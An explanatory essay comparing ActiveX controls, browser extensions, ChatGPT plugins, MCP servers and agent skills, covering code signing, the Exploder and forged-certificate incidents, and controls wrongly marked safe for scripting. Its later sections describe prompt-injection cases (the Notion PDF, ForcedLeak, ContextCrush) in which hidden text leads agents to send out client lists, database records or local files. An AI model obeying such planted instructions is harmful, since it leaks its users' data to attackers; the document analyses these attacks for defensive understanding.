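# ActiveX, browser extensions and ChatGPT plugins as precedents for third-party tools in AI agents

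## What hosts, controls, extensions, plugins and agent tools are

Many programs can load software from third parties, such as an ad blocker in a web browser or a connection to a travel site in a chatbot. The program that people already use and trust is the *host*, and whatever a third party adds to it is a *component*. Internet Explorer became a host for ActiveX controls in 1996, other browsers added support for extensions, and OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to plugins in 2023. AI agents are the newest hosts. An agent is an application in which a language model, an AI system that reads and produces text, also chooses and carries out actions such as running a command or sending an email. Its components are mostly called tools and skills.

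### Why hosts admit outsiders

A host's maker cannot build everything its users want, and often has no reason to try. The CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) reports that for many organisations, ready-made controls were the cheapest or most convenient way to get a function they needed. (The centre, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University, had gathered twenty invited experts that August to work out when people could use ActiveX safely.) ChatGPT lacked more of what its users wanted. OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), explains that a language model on its own can only emit text and learns only from its training data, which goes out of date. Such a model could not look up today's air fares or book a seat.

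Once several companies had assistants to connect, the number of connections became a problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as M × N. With M applications and N outside services, somebody has to write a separate connector for every pair, so ten assistants and fifty services would need 500. If all sixty makers follow one protocol, each writes its own side once.

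In return, the host gives the add-on access to the user's data and accounts. An extension can see a bank's pages while the user has an account open. *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025) reported that by September 2025 Anthropic's assistant Claude could read and answer a user's email, create calendar events and connect to the payment service Stripe. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* adds files, airlines and restaurants to the list of connections. Less visibly, the add-on also benefits from the user's trust in the host. Someone who has used a browser for years without harm may well trust a control that opens inside it.

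### Five kinds of component

An *ActiveX control* is a piece of native Windows code, meaning code that runs directly on the machine, which a web page could have Internet Explorer download and run. The page's author inserted an OBJECT tag that identified the control and gave the address of a copy. On reaching the tag, as O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* sets out, the browser downloaded the control, optionally checked its digital signature (Microsoft's system for this was Authenticode), loaded it into its own memory and executed it. After that the control could stay on the machine, ready for use without another download. Most early controls added something to one region of a page: an animation, say, or at the ambitious end a working spreadsheet. But a control could also do anything else that the user could do on that computer. Native controls ran without a *sandbox*, a restricted environment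 that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine. (Controls in Java were an exception, since the browser could confine those.)

*Higher-Order Concurrent Win32 Programming* traces ActiveX controls back to add-ons for Visual Basic, a Microsoft programming tool. The add-ons' successors had to implement so many interfaces that they were poorly suited to downloading, and ActiveX relaxed those requirements.

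A *browser extension* is an add-on that runs inside a browser and can read or change the pages the user visits. An ad blocker, for example, removes advertisements from pages as they load. Interfaces for extending a browser are slightly older than ActiveX. *Survey of Technologies for Web Application Development* (2008) lists one from 1995, in the early browser NCSA Mosaic, as among the first, and puts ActiveX and Netscape's plug-ins in the same family. Extensions in the present sense spread later, with Firefox from 2004 and Chrome from 2010. The user chooses and installs an extension, whereas the web page requested a control. Once installed, an extension may keep running on every site, including those where the user has logged in. Browsers came to limit this through *permissions*, which are powers that a component requests and the host enforces.

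A *ChatGPT plugin* was a third-party web service that ChatGPT could call. OpenAI launched plugins in March 2023 with a dozen outside partners, including the travel-search company KAYAK. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) uses KAYAK's plugin as its worked example. The supplier described its service in a file called the manifest and used a second file to list the requests its server would answer. When a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT added the description and the list to the model's input text. If the user then wanted a flight to Lisbon, the model would judge from the description that KAYAK was relevant, choose the flight-search request and fill in the origin and dates. ChatGPT would send the request, KAYAK's server would run the search, and the model would read the reply and write it up for the user.

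The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agent hosts to outside programs called servers. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and, in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, offered ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol, uses "host" only for the application the user interacts with, and "client" for the connector inside the host that handles a single server.

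A server mainly offers *tools*, which are functions that the model can choose to call. One GitHub tool might open a bug report, and another might read a file. Each comes with a *tool description*, in which the supplier tells the model what the tool does and when to use it. These descriptions add to the text the model has to read. Simon Willison (2026) relays on his blog an August 2025 estimate by the programmer Geoffrey Huntley that the GitHub server alone added 93 tools, which took up 55,000 of the about 176,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a typical coding agent had free.

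Willison (2024) noted in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, on the day of release, that servers in the first version were processes that the Claude desktop application ran on the user's computer. A supplier can also run the server itself and let hosts connect to it over the internet. Users see much the same list of tools either way, but the two arrangements differ greatly in security.

An *agent skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. According to the standard's site, Agent Skills, the only required file is SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and the instructions. Li and colleagues print a typical example for PDF files. According to the skill's description, the agent should use it whenever the user mentions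 PDFs. The agent then follows the instructions to run a script from the same folder that extracts the text.

Agents first load the short descriptions of skills, then the full instructions of a skill that fits the task, and run its scripts only when they need them. A user can therefore keep a large library of skills without filling the model's context window. Writing a skill requires no programming, which must have helped the format spread to several dozen agent products. People also share skills through public collections such as ClawHub, where users of the agent OpenClaw download skills that let it control other applications (Krebs on Security, 2026).

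The meaning of "plugin" has since changed. In *Packaged, But Not Portable*, Sahu (2026) used the word for an installable bundle of skills, MCP servers and similar parts, and collected 68,072 of these from public GitHub repositories. They share little with ChatGPT plugins beyond the name. They can put code on the user's machine, which ChatGPT plugins never did, so lessons from the ChatGPT plugins of 2023 do not automatically apply to them.

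### Chronology, 1996 to 2026

- 1996: Internet Explorer 3.0 runs ActiveX controls from web pages.
- 2004: Firefox 1.0 appears with support for extensions; Chrome follows in 2010.
- 23 March 2023: OpenAI announces ChatGPT plugins.
- 9 April 2024: OpenAI shuts plugins down, three weeks after it stopped new plugin conversations, by Li and colleagues' account.
- 25 November 2024: Anthropic releases MCP.
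- 16 October 2025: Anthropic introduces agent skills, and on 18 December publishes the format as an open standard.
- 9 December 2025: Anthropic gives MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.
- 24 July 2026: a common format for bundles, Agent Plugins v1.0.0, appears.
- 28 July 2026: MCP receives what Willison considers its most significant revision since launch.
- 22 October 2026: Anthropic donates the skills standard to the same foundation.

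### Where the code runs

| What is loaded | Where it runs | Whose powers it uses |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveX control (native code) | The user's computer, outside any sandbox | The user's |
| Browser extension | Inside the user's browser | The browser's access to pages and logins, within the permissions granted |
| ChatGPT plugin | The supplier's server | The supplier's, plus any account the user links |
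| Remote MCP server | The supplier's server | The supplier's, plus any account the user links |
| Local MCP server | The user's computer | Usually the user's |
| Agent skill (instructions, often scripts) | The model reads the instructions; scripts run on the user's computer or in a sandbox | The agent's, often the same as the user's |

The code of a ChatGPT plugin or a remote MCP server runs on the supplier's machine, and the host receives only text and data, so that code cannot erase the user's disk. An ActiveX control could, and so can a local MCP server or a skill's script if the host does not confine it. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) therefore treats tools as arbitrary code execution and requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before calling one.

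Some cases don't fit neatly into one row of the table. Under an official extension to the protocol, servers can now supply small interactive web pages as well as text, and the host displays these pages in a sandboxed frame (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Where a skill's scripts run depends on the host product and its settings. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local permissions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code has since gained optional isolation.

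Text can also do damage when a language model reads it. *Prompt injection* is text from an outside source that the model treats as an instruction. Willison relays a case from September 2025 involving the agent in Notion, a workplace notes application. Abi Raghuram prepared a PDF with hidden white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary of the PDF, the text would instruct the agent to read a client list, join the names and revenue figures into one long web address, and pass that address to its search tool. The search request would send the data to the attacker's site.

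None of the components in that case was malicious. The hostile text came from a document, but it could also come from a tool description or a server's reply. Skills add a further problem because the agent is meant to follow their instructions, and Li and colleagues find that the format has no structural boundary between instructions and data. Keeping a supplier's code at a distance therefore protects the user only partly, because the supplier's text still reaches a model that may have access to the user's email and files. Privacy International concludes that the industry has no real answer to prompt injection.

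### The comparison with earlier platforms

Researchers have drawn on precedents from the start. Iqbal and colleagues started from known attacks on the web, phones and connected household devices when they catalogued possible attacks on ChatGPT plugins. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) likens skill collections, which indexed over 98,000 skills within three months of launch, to early extension marketplaces with few gatekeepers. Second Thoughts' essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* draws a looser parallel between agents and a general-purpose operating system that hackers found easy to exploit.

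*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit comparison, covering browser extensions, code editor add-ons, packages from the npm code library, MCP servers and agent skills. It rates extensions as sandboxed and moderately vetted, and skills as having full code execution and minimal vetting. Its table omits ActiveX, but a skill with scripts on an unconfined machine is closer to a 1996 control than to a modern extension in where its code runs and what powers it has. Skills differ from both in autonomy, which the table rates as none for extensions and high for skills. A web page's author decided which ActiveX control to call, whereas an agent's model chooses a skill based on a plain-language description.

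Sources disagree about how much the lessons of older ecosystems apply to agent tools. The blogger windshock argues that the real risk of MCP is not prompt injection but a settings file that quietly determines which programs run, a fault familiar from decades of software that accepted remote commands. *Do Not Mention This to the User* identifies attacks written as plain instructions, with no malicious code to detect, as one of the main differences from older ecosystems. The old remedies should largely transfer if windshock is right, but signatures and sandboxes will not prevent all of the harm if an attack can consist entirely of prose.

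Both can be true of different components, so the analogy has to be tested one mechanism at a time. The questions are who vouches for a component, what it may do, what prompts the host shows the user, who checks the component, what happens when it changes, and how it can be removed from the machine.

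## How ActiveX relied on signatures to decide what could run

ActiveX relied on publishers to vouch for their components. Microsoft's *Proposal for Authenticating Code Via the Internet* (April 1996) begins by contrasting downloads with boxed software. A shopper can see the brand and the shrink-wrap, but someone who downloads a file cannot tell who published it or whether anyone altered it on the way. Microsoft built Authenticode to supply both facts and launched it on 7 August 1996 with VeriSign, a company that issues digital certificates.

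### From certificate to running control

A publisher first bought a certificate, a tamper-proof file that ties a name to a cryptographic key. VeriSign acted as the *certificate authority*, checking applicants' identities and issuing the certificates. As Johns (1996) explains in *Signing and Marking ActiveX Controls*, an individual paid $20 a year and gave a name, address, e-mail address, date of birth and Social Security number. A company paid $400 a year and needed a rating from the business credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Authenticode* (1996), VeriSign used the rating to judge whether the company was commercially viable, and issued certificates within three to five business days. Applicants also had to promise not to sign malicious code, in what O'Reilly's *Microsoft's Authenticode Technology* calls the Software Publisher's Pledge.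 None of these steps included inspecting the software.

The publisher then signed the finished control. A signing tool ran the code through a one-way hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short digest, and encrypted the digest with the publisher's private key. The tool inserted the encrypted digest into the file along with the certificate, which holds the matching public key.

The OBJECT tag in a web page identified the control by its class ID, a long number. Internet Explorer first looked for that number in the Windows registry, the system's database of settings. If the number was not there, the browser downloaded the file, used the public key to recover the original file's hash from the signature, and compared it with the hash of the download. If the two matched, nobody had changed the file since the publisher signed it.

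The browser then showed the user a dialog with the publisher's name. If the user agreed, the control installed itself and ran with all the user's permissions. The dialog also had two checkboxes, and ticking either one let later controls from the same source install without a prompt.

Internet Explorer did not check a control's signature again after installing it. According to Johns, the browser treated an installed control as safe even if it had arrived unsigned. The CERT Coordination Center adds that one person's consent installed the control for every user of the computer. Any web page could then try to call the control, and the main remaining check was a pair of safety marks that the control's own author normally set.

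Internet Explorer 3.0 applied a stricter rule to unsigned code. At the default safety level, "high", it refused to install unsigned controls. At "medium" it asked the user, and at "none" it allowed every control.

### Microsoft's case for accountability

Java offered another way to run strangers' code. Java programs embedded in web pages, called applets, ran in a sandbox and could not, for instance, open the user's files. Microsoft included a Java sandbox in Internet Explorer, but objected that sandboxes block richer programs that people might want. Microsoft's FAQ *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) calls the sandbox the right approach in many cases, but argues that programs that have to go beyond it need a different safeguard, and proposes accountability. The FAQ adds that reports over the previous six months had shown that sandboxes alone were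 inadequate.

*Introduction to Code Signing*, a help text for developers, starts from the premise that accountability deters people from distributing harmful code. Publishers who signed their programs would have a reputation to lose and could face legal action. Microsoft expected the quality of downloaded software to approach that of software in shops. It did not claim that a signature showed that a program was free of bugs or malicious intent. In the slides for *Trust Management and Internet Client Security*, Dillaway, a Microsoft program manager, equates a signature with shrink-wrap and lists "No restrictions on functionality" as part of the model.

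Some of this was fair. Netscape Navigator 3.0 did not check signatures on its plug-ins, so its users knew less about what they were installing than Internet Explorer users did. Netscape and Sun, the company behind Java, had both announced that they would support code signing to let applets act outside the sandbox. Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and leading critic of ActiveX, agreed that sandboxes failed. His slides, *Java Security*, attribute most Java breaches to breakdowns in type safety (the rules that stop a program from treating one kind of data as another). He contrasts the risk that hostile Java code may break out of the sandbox with the risk that ActiveX users may trust too many programs.

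But some of these failures are easier to repair than others. Hopwood (1997), in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*, points out that a browser's maker can fix a browser bug in the next version. If attackers abuse a signed control, however, the browser's maker, the control's author, the certificate authority and the user can do very little. The bugs in early Java sandboxes were therefore an argument for better sandboxes at least as much as for signatures.

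Signatures and confinement can also work together. Internet Explorer 4.0 let the publisher of a signed Java applet list the permissions it needed, and the browser stopped the applet if it attempted anything else. For a native control, the signature could be used only to decide whether to run it at all. The experts at the CERT Coordination Center's 2000 workshop thought that people should ideally decide based on what a program can do, but with ActiveX they had to go by where it seemed to come from.

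It was also unclear what a signer was accountable for. The Microsoft FAQ told developers that signing "does not imply liability", although federal law prohibited the intentional distribution of malicious code. Hopwood wrote to the developer of one signed control that attackers could easily misuse. The developer took a signature to mean authorship, not responsibility.

### The Exploder control

Fred McLain, a programmer in the Seattle area, soon tested the accountability argument by posting an ActiveX control called Exploder on his website on 17 June 1996. It waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and, on computers with power-saving hardware, switched off the machine. McLain did not hide any of this. His page described the control as a demonstration of security problems in Internet Explorer, as quoted in a message that Trei (1996) forwarded in *ActiveX security hole reported*.

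On 23 August McLain signed Exploder with an individual publisher's certificate from VeriSign. The default setting had blocked the unsigned version, but the browser would now offer users the same control with McLain's verified name on it.

VeriSign asked McLain to take the control down, and he refused. After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked his certificate, the first time it had done so without the holder's permission, according to O'Reilly. McLain said he had shown restraint, since the control could just as easily have planted a virus or reformatted the disk. Microsoft and VeriSign replied that he had broken the pledge and that Exploder was an actual attack.

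The revocation did little for Internet Explorer 3.0 users, because that version could not check with VeriSign whether a certificate was still valid. McLain, worried by his lawyers, eventually removed the control, but this did not help much either. Garfinkel wrote in the magazine column *Deadly Controls* that he had put a copy, still with McLain's signature, on his own site.

Sources disagree about when Internet Explorer began checking for revoked certificates. O'Reilly credits version 3.0.1, released soon afterwards, with checking for them in real time. But in June 1997, Microsoft (1997) wrote that revocation checking "will be implemented" in Internet Explorer 4.0. The update it was then offering to more than 15 million users of version 3.0 confirmed only that a publisher had signed while the certificate was in date. Microsoft is the better authority on its own product, and Hopwood supports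 its chronology. In October 1997, more than a year after McLain signed Exploder, he found the check in version 4.0, switched off by default.

Version 3.01 demonstrably changed the dialog. It displayed individual and commercial publishers differently and offered only one of the two tick boxes for individual publishers.

Supporters of ActiveX thought the affair showed that Authenticode worked, because McLain had signed a hostile control, VeriSign had revoked his certificate, and the damage was contained. Opponents answered that people had escaped something worse only because McLain was open about what he was doing. The opponents' argument is stronger. McLain had published the control under his own name two months before he signed it, so nobody needed the signature to find him, and the case is weak evidence that Authenticode would work against a signer who wants to stay hidden. Garfinkel reports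 McLain's own idea for such an attack, a three-dimensional Minesweeper game that searches the disk for confidential documents, encrypts them and sends them abroad.

A second incident that September involved a signed program but no ill will. *Security flaw in Microsft Explorer* (Howland, 1996) forwards a CNET report about the program, which the start-up InfoSpace had made and the search engine Lycos offered on its site. Once installed, the program added InfoSpace to the browser's list of trusted publishers, so that further InfoSpace software could install itself without a warning. InfoSpace called this a bug and supplied a new version. A Microsoft manager complained that the program had turned users' one-time decision to trust it into a persistent one. The browser could hardly have prevented this, because a program with all the user's powers can also change the user's security settings.

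### Two certificates in Microsoft's name

When Microsoft (1996) announced Authenticode, it claimed that the identity checks eliminated "any worry" about impostors. On 29 and 30 January 2001, VeriSign issued two commercial code-signing certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to a person who falsely claimed to work there. VeriSign later blamed human error. Its routine fraud screening caught the mistake, but Microsoft heard of it only in mid-March, about six weeks after the certificates were issued. Microsoft (2001) warned the public on 22 March in security bulletin MS01-017.

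Anyone who held the matching private keys could sign a control, and the dialog would display Microsoft's name. The one safeguard was that Internet Explorer trusted individual certificates rather than publisher names, so even users who had chosen to always trust Microsoft would see a prompt the first time one of these certificates was used. They could then open the certificate and tell from its date that it was fake, since Microsoft had no genuine certificates from those two days. Microsoft conceded in the bulletin that even a security-conscious user might have agreed to run the control.

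VeriSign revoked both certificates and added them to its revocation list, a file that names every certificate it has withdrawn. A browser is supposed to find this list through an address in the certificate itself, called the CRL distribution point, but VeriSign's code-signing certificates did not contain one, so no browser could find the list automatically. Microsoft's *Response to Inaccurate Crypto-Gram Article on VeriSign Certificates* dates Windows' support for revocation lists to 1998 and early 1999, depending on the version, but CERT (2001) noted that Internet Explorer did not check for revocations automatically. Other authorities also omitted the address. Levy (2001), writing to the Bugtraq security mailing list, looked at most of the authorities' certificates that came with Internet Explorer and found the address in fewer than half.

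Microsoft eventually had to change its customers' computers with an update, which it wrote for every version of Windows since 1995. The update installed a list containing the two certificates, added software to check it, and turned on revocation checking for software publishers. Users had to install the update themselves, and moving to one of the Windows or Internet Explorer versions then on sale disabled it. It also came too late for anyone who had already run a program signed with one of the certificates. Microsoft's *Understanding Certificate Revocation Checks* (2011) shows that the publisher check was on by default by then, even on Windows XP.

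A clerk issued the certificates by mistake, and they stayed usable because a line of data was missing, so nobody had to break any cryptography.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The experts at the CERT Coordination Center's workshop warned that even if the signer's identity is right and the revocation list works, a signature does not guarantee that the signer is well-meaning or competent. They noted that "unsafe controls can come from trusted sources", and that safe controls can come from untrusted ones.

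According to O'Reilly's book of the late 1990s, there were no known cases of anyone secretly releasing a malicious signed control, and the workshop in 2000 found very few openly malicious controls. Later problems were more commercial. *How VeriSign Could Stop Drive-By Downloads* (Edelman, 2005) describes how, from 2002, companies used ActiveX prompts on unrelated websites to install advertising and tracking software. These controls had valid signatures, including one from a company that VeriSign had certified under the name "click yes to continue".

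VeriSign's contract allowed it to revoke such certificates, but its code-signing page had no complaint form, although people had been asking for a procedure since January 2000. VeriSign disabled the "click yes to continue" certificate the day Edelman published his article. An eWeek columnist who had spoken to the company accepted that the problem was largely over. Edelman disagreed. He thought hundreds, perhaps thousands, of certificates were still being used in violation of VeriSign's rules. Accountability does little to restrain publishers like these, who were not hiding and could point out that the user had clicked yes.

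A signer's competence is harder to deal with, because the signer may be entirely honest. Suppose a reputable company signs a control, discovers a flaw and releases a corrected version. The old version's signature is still valid, so an attacker can put that version on any website and rely on the company's good name to get users to install it. Hopwood found that this worked even on a machine that already had the corrected version. The attacker only had to specify a high version number for the old file in the web page, because the browser did not check that number against the file itself.

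Revocation was a poor remedy for this because it applied to the publisher's certificate and not to one control, so the company would have had to sign all its other controls again. Stopping a single control took a separate mechanism, the kill bit. At first, a flawed control's signature would at least lapse when its certificate expired, typically after a year. Microsoft's *Important Release Information* describes the time stamps that arrived with a 1997 update to Internet Explorer 3.02. They proved that the publisher had signed while the certificate was valid, so publishers no longer had to re-sign old software every year. But this also meant that a flawed control with a time stamp stayed acceptable indefinitely.

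The workshop considered *repurposing*, in which attackers use a legitimate control for their own ends, a significantly greater concern than malicious controls. A signature does not protect against repurposing, because the control is still code that the publisher signed.

### The conditions for accountability

Accountability protects people only if a victim notices the harm, traces it to a control and reaches the person who signed it. Revocation then has to take effect on other people's computers before much more damage is done. Tech Monitor reported that Felten doubted whether Authenticode delivered even accountability, and O'Reilly explains the reasons.

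An ActiveX control could turn on the computer's microphone or copy credit card numbers from the disk while the user saw only the animation it was supposed to show. Such harm was also hard to trace because Internet Explorer kept no detailed record of the controls it had downloaded, and a control could delete itself. O'Reilly imagines a company that accepts signed code from 30 other firms, three of them competitors, and then finds a program on one computer that has been stealing passwords. All 30 signatures are genuine, so the company cannot use them to identify the culprit, who has probably replaced the control on the web page with a harmless one. The company can reconstruct what happened only if it has kept a copy of everything its staff downloaded.

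Even a victim who finds the publisher may have no practical recourse. The publisher may be in another country, disbanded or bankrupt, and a lawsuit could cost hundreds of times what the lost data was worth. Exploder met the first three conditions because McLain wanted people to notice, but it failed the fourth.

Signing still allowed a browser to detect whether a file had been altered after the publisher signed it, which was not possible with the unsigned plug-ins of the time. Publishers adopted it quickly. Twenty developers had signed code by the launch, and Microsoft (1996) counted more than 50 supporting companies a month later. The CERT Coordination Center's experts judged that Authenticode gave as much protection from intentionally malicious controls "as can reasonably be expected". It is uncertain how much signing deterred attackers, because they had easier routes. The I Love You virus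 of 2000, for example, spread as an e-mail attachment that people chose to open.

Signatures probably worked best inside organisations. The workshop's report describes a company that sets up a board to approve controls, possibly after reviewing the code. The board signs what it approves, and administrators set every browser in the company to accept only the board's signature. The signature then means that somebody has looked at the control, and a user with a problem knows whom to ask.

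### What registries check about publishers of agent tools

For agent tools, publisher checks mostly establish who controls an account or a web domain. The official MCP Registry, a public index of servers, opened in preview in September 2025 with a rule that ties a server's name to one or the other. Publishing under a GitHub user's name requires logging in to that account, and publishing under a company's domain requires adding a record to the domain's settings or placing a file on its website. If the entry points to a package in a code library such as npm, the package must contain the server's name, which prevents people from listing somebody else's package as their own.

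The domain check is stronger than Authenticode in one respect. It is automatic, so an impostor cannot talk a clerk into issuing a name, as one did in 2001. But the owner of a domain called click-yes-to-continue would pass. The check is also weaker than Authenticode because it does not establish a legal name or postal address, so a victim may find an account but not the person or company behind it.

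Skills often come with less evidence of who published them than signed ActiveX controls did. A SKILL.md file does not have to identify its publisher. In early 2026, the public collection ClawHub asked publishers for a GitHub account at least one week old. In 1996, an individual who wanted to sign an ActiveX control had to pay $20 and provide a Social Security number.

Publishers can sign some agent components. Anthropic's bundle format for local MCP servers includes a signing command, but signing is optional. Signatures suit local servers and skills reasonably well because the host loads the same files that the publisher signed. They do not suit remote servers, because the host never receives the code and the supplier can change it at any time. The host can verify only which domain it is connected to.

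A signed skill would also have the weaknesses of a signed control, including old versions with known flaws. The signature would show who wrote the instructions, but the agent would follow them even if they were not in the user's interest. However, harm may be easier to trace than it was in 1996. Internet Explorer kept no detailed log, whereas an agent host passes on every tool call and can record the call, its arguments and the reply. The log would still miss whatever a local server does on the machine between calls.

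## How trustworthy components were misused by hostile content

An attacker did not need to write a malicious ActiveX control if a useful one was already on the victim's computer. Any web page could repurpose that control. According to Microsoft's *Designing Secure ActiveX Controls*, the page needed only the class ID to call it.

The calls came from scripts, the short programs in web pages. Internet Explorer kept scripts in a sandbox, but a script could escape it by calling a control. The CERT Coordination Center noted that scripts call controls "translucently", meaning that users may not notice a page is using a control and may have no way to find out before opening it. Email messages could make such calls too. Every legitimate control was therefore a possible way into a network, which helps explain why the workshop's experts worried more about legitimate controls being repurposed than about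 hostile ones.

### What "safe for scripting" promised

Microsoft (1996) warned in its developer documentation that a program can be safe when a user operates it but dangerous when a script does. Its example was Microsoft Word, which a malicious script could use to delete files or install viruses. Microsoft therefore required each control's author to vouch that the control was safe for scripts to operate.

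An author who marked a control "safe for scripting" promised that no script, however malicious, could use it to corrupt the user's data or leak information. An author who marked it "safe for initialization" promised that it would do no harm whatever data a page supplied when the control started. The author either set these marks in the Windows registry or built an interface into the control that let the browser query them.

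By default, ActiveX controls were not marked as safe for scripting. At the high security level, Internet Explorer blocked scripts on untrusted pages from using an unmarked control. At medium it asked the user whether to allow them, and at low it allowed them.

Nobody checked whether a control's mark was true. Microsoft admitted that "a control can lie", but argued that a malicious author had no reason to lie, since the control could do its damage directly, without any script. That is a fair answer for dishonest authors, but it doesn't cover honest authors who marked their controls incorrectly, which was unusually easy to do.

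To be safe, a scriptable ActiveX control had to behave well in response to any input, in any order, from a caller trying to do harm, but most programmers test only the uses they expect. Java applets all shared one sandbox, which the browser's maker maintained, while each scriptable control had to implement its own security policy, or "in effect, its own sandbox", as the CERT Coordination Center put it. The centre cited then-recent flaws in Netscape's Java code as evidence that even a single sandbox is difficult to build.

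Microsoft gave authors a list of questions, including whether the control could read or delete files, pass data from one website to another, or run programs without notice. If any answer was yes, the author should probably leave the control unmarked or restrict the sites that could use it. But Microsoft also called the security of a control "ultimately a subjective judgment", and the author making that judgment had an interest in the outcome, because a control meant for web pages was not much use if scripts could not reach it. In 2000, a user who needed one unmarked control had to allow all unmarked controls.

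### The Office 2000 UA control

Office 2000 included a control, called UA, that ran the help system's "Show Me" feature and could operate Office's own dialog boxes. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Office 2000 UA Control incorrectly marked safe for scripting* (2000), Microsoft had signed the control correctly but wrongly marked it as safe for scripting.

A hostile web page or email could therefore use the control to change Office's settings. Most seriously, it could turn off the warnings about macros, which are small programs stored in documents. It could then link to a second document, whose macros would run without confirmation and could do almost anything. With the default settings of Internet Explorer 5 and Outlook 2000, the attack worked as soon as the victim viewed the page or email, without their opening an attachment or clicking through a warning. L0pht Research Labs and @Stake,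 two security firms, discovered the flaw, which became public in May 2000.

The control worked correctly. "Show Me" needed the ability to operate Office, and the mistake was letting untrusted scripts use it too. Microsoft's patch installed a version without the dangerous functions, so "Show Me" stopped working. The workshop's experts meant this kind of difficulty when they noted that some functions cannot be provided securely at all.

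Attackers exploited controls that were wrongly marked as safe. Dormann and Plakosh's *Vulnerability Detection in ActiveX Controls through Automated Fuzz Testing* describes one from Microsoft, scriptlet.typelib, which the KAK virus used widely.

### The Dranzer study

A 2008 paper by Dormann and Plakosh, who worked at CERT, gives the best available evidence on how often the marks were wrong. They used Dranzer, a tool CERT had built for *fuzz testing*, which means automatically feeding a program malformed input and recording what breaks.

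Dormann and Plakosh drew their sample from web forums, where people with browser trouble often posted reports from a program called HijackThis for others to diagnose. HijackThis lists the parts of a Windows system that can affect browsing, including every ActiveX control the machine has downloaded and the address it came from. Dormann and Plakosh used these addresses to collect 5,956 controls.

Developers had marked 3,097 of these controls, or 52 per cent, as safe for scripting, safe for initialization or both. Similar components that were not made for the web carried the marks far less often. A standard Windows XP machine had 2,701 such components, of which 13.9 per cent were marked, and the CD-burning program Nero 8 installed 1,053, of which four were marked.

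Dranzer tested the marked controls because those were the ones an attacker's page could send data to. Its test inputs were crude, such as very long text or a negative number.

| Result | Controls | Share of the 3,097 marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,779 | 57.4% |
| Hung | 613 | 19.8% |
| Crashed | 705 | 22.8% |
| Crashed in a way that looked likely to be exploitable | 284 (included in the 705) | 9.2% |

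About one marked control in eleven probably had a flaw that a web page could use to run an attacker's code. The 284 is an estimate from the pattern of the crashes, not a count of working attacks. The sample was also not random, because the reports came from people with computer trouble who posted on forums where analysts were partly looking for spyware. Some of the controls were therefore probably unwanted software rather than the work of careful publishers.

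The study must have undercounted flaws in other ways too. Dormann and Plakosh write that their tests were finding "only the simplest" overflow bugs, in which a value is too large for the space the program has for it. Dranzer also called each control's functions in one fixed order, so it missed flaws that only another order would expose.

More seriously, Dranzer could not recognise a function that was dangerous by design. Function names are not a reliable indication, since one called DownloadAndExecute may be safe and one called S may be dangerous. Dranzer could only list the functions for a person to test by hand. It would presumably have passed the Office 2000 UA control, because that control worked as Microsoft had designed it.

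Even checking whether a control was safe could be hazardous, because Internet Explorer had to start the control's code to query its interface. In 2005 Shane Hird reported on the Bugtraq mailing list that this could crash the browser, and that attackers could exploit some of the crashes. The components that caused them were probably never meant for a browser. Dormann and Plakosh repeated CERT's advice to turn ActiveX off for internet sites, although Internet Explorer left it on by default.

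### Locking a control to its own site

Microsoft recommended that developers who had to mark a control safe limit which sites could script it, and supplied a code template called SiteLock for this. When the browser queried a site-locked control, the answer depended on the page's domain, so a bank's control could report itself safe on the bank's pages and unsafe everywhere else. The developer then had to guarantee only that the control was safe with a few known callers, which is much easier to ensure.

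Locking a control to particular sites was only a partial remedy. Dormann and Plakosh point out that an attacker who can tamper with how a computer looks up site names can bypass the lock. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the bank's own site to insert a script into its pages could presumably have bypassed it too. The control's author also had to add the lock, and it did not suit a control meant for every site, such as a media player. If the author did nothing, a kill bit could still stop the control from loading.

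### Honest tools driven by hostile text

An agent's tools are open to the same kind of misuse. An email tool is working correctly when it sends whatever the model tells it to. But the model also reads messages, documents and web pages from strangers, and a prompt injection in any of them may lead it to call the email tool. In the Notion case, instructions in a PDF could lead the model to send out a client list through an ordinary search tool.

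Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes further cases. In ForcedLeak, hostile instructions were submitted through a web form for sales enquiries and saved as a record in a Salesforce customer database. When an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's agent, to process the enquiry, it looked up sensitive records and sent them out through an image URL. In ContextCrush, software documentation that a programmer's agent consulted contained instructions to read local files and copy their contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled.

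The database lookup and the GitHub connection worked as designed, so both cases resemble the Office 2000 UA control more than the overflow bugs that Dranzer found. Feeding malformed input to each tool would not have exposed either problem.

However, a script called an ActiveX control directly, naming the function and supplying the arguments, whereas hostile text in an agent can only influence the model, which decides whether to call a tool, which one and with what arguments. The model may ignore the text, so the attack may fail. Even so, Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that repeatable attacks have succeeded against agents built on state-of-the-art models, and that nobody can guarantee safety inside a language model. The attacker may also need less technical knowledge than with ActiveX, because the model works out how to use the tool.

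ActiveX developers could have a control check its input and identify the site calling it. Developers of tools for AI agents lose these defenses because the model sits between the content and the tool. An email tool, for example, receives a well-formed request from the user's own agent, and the request looks the same whether the user or a hostile document prompted it.

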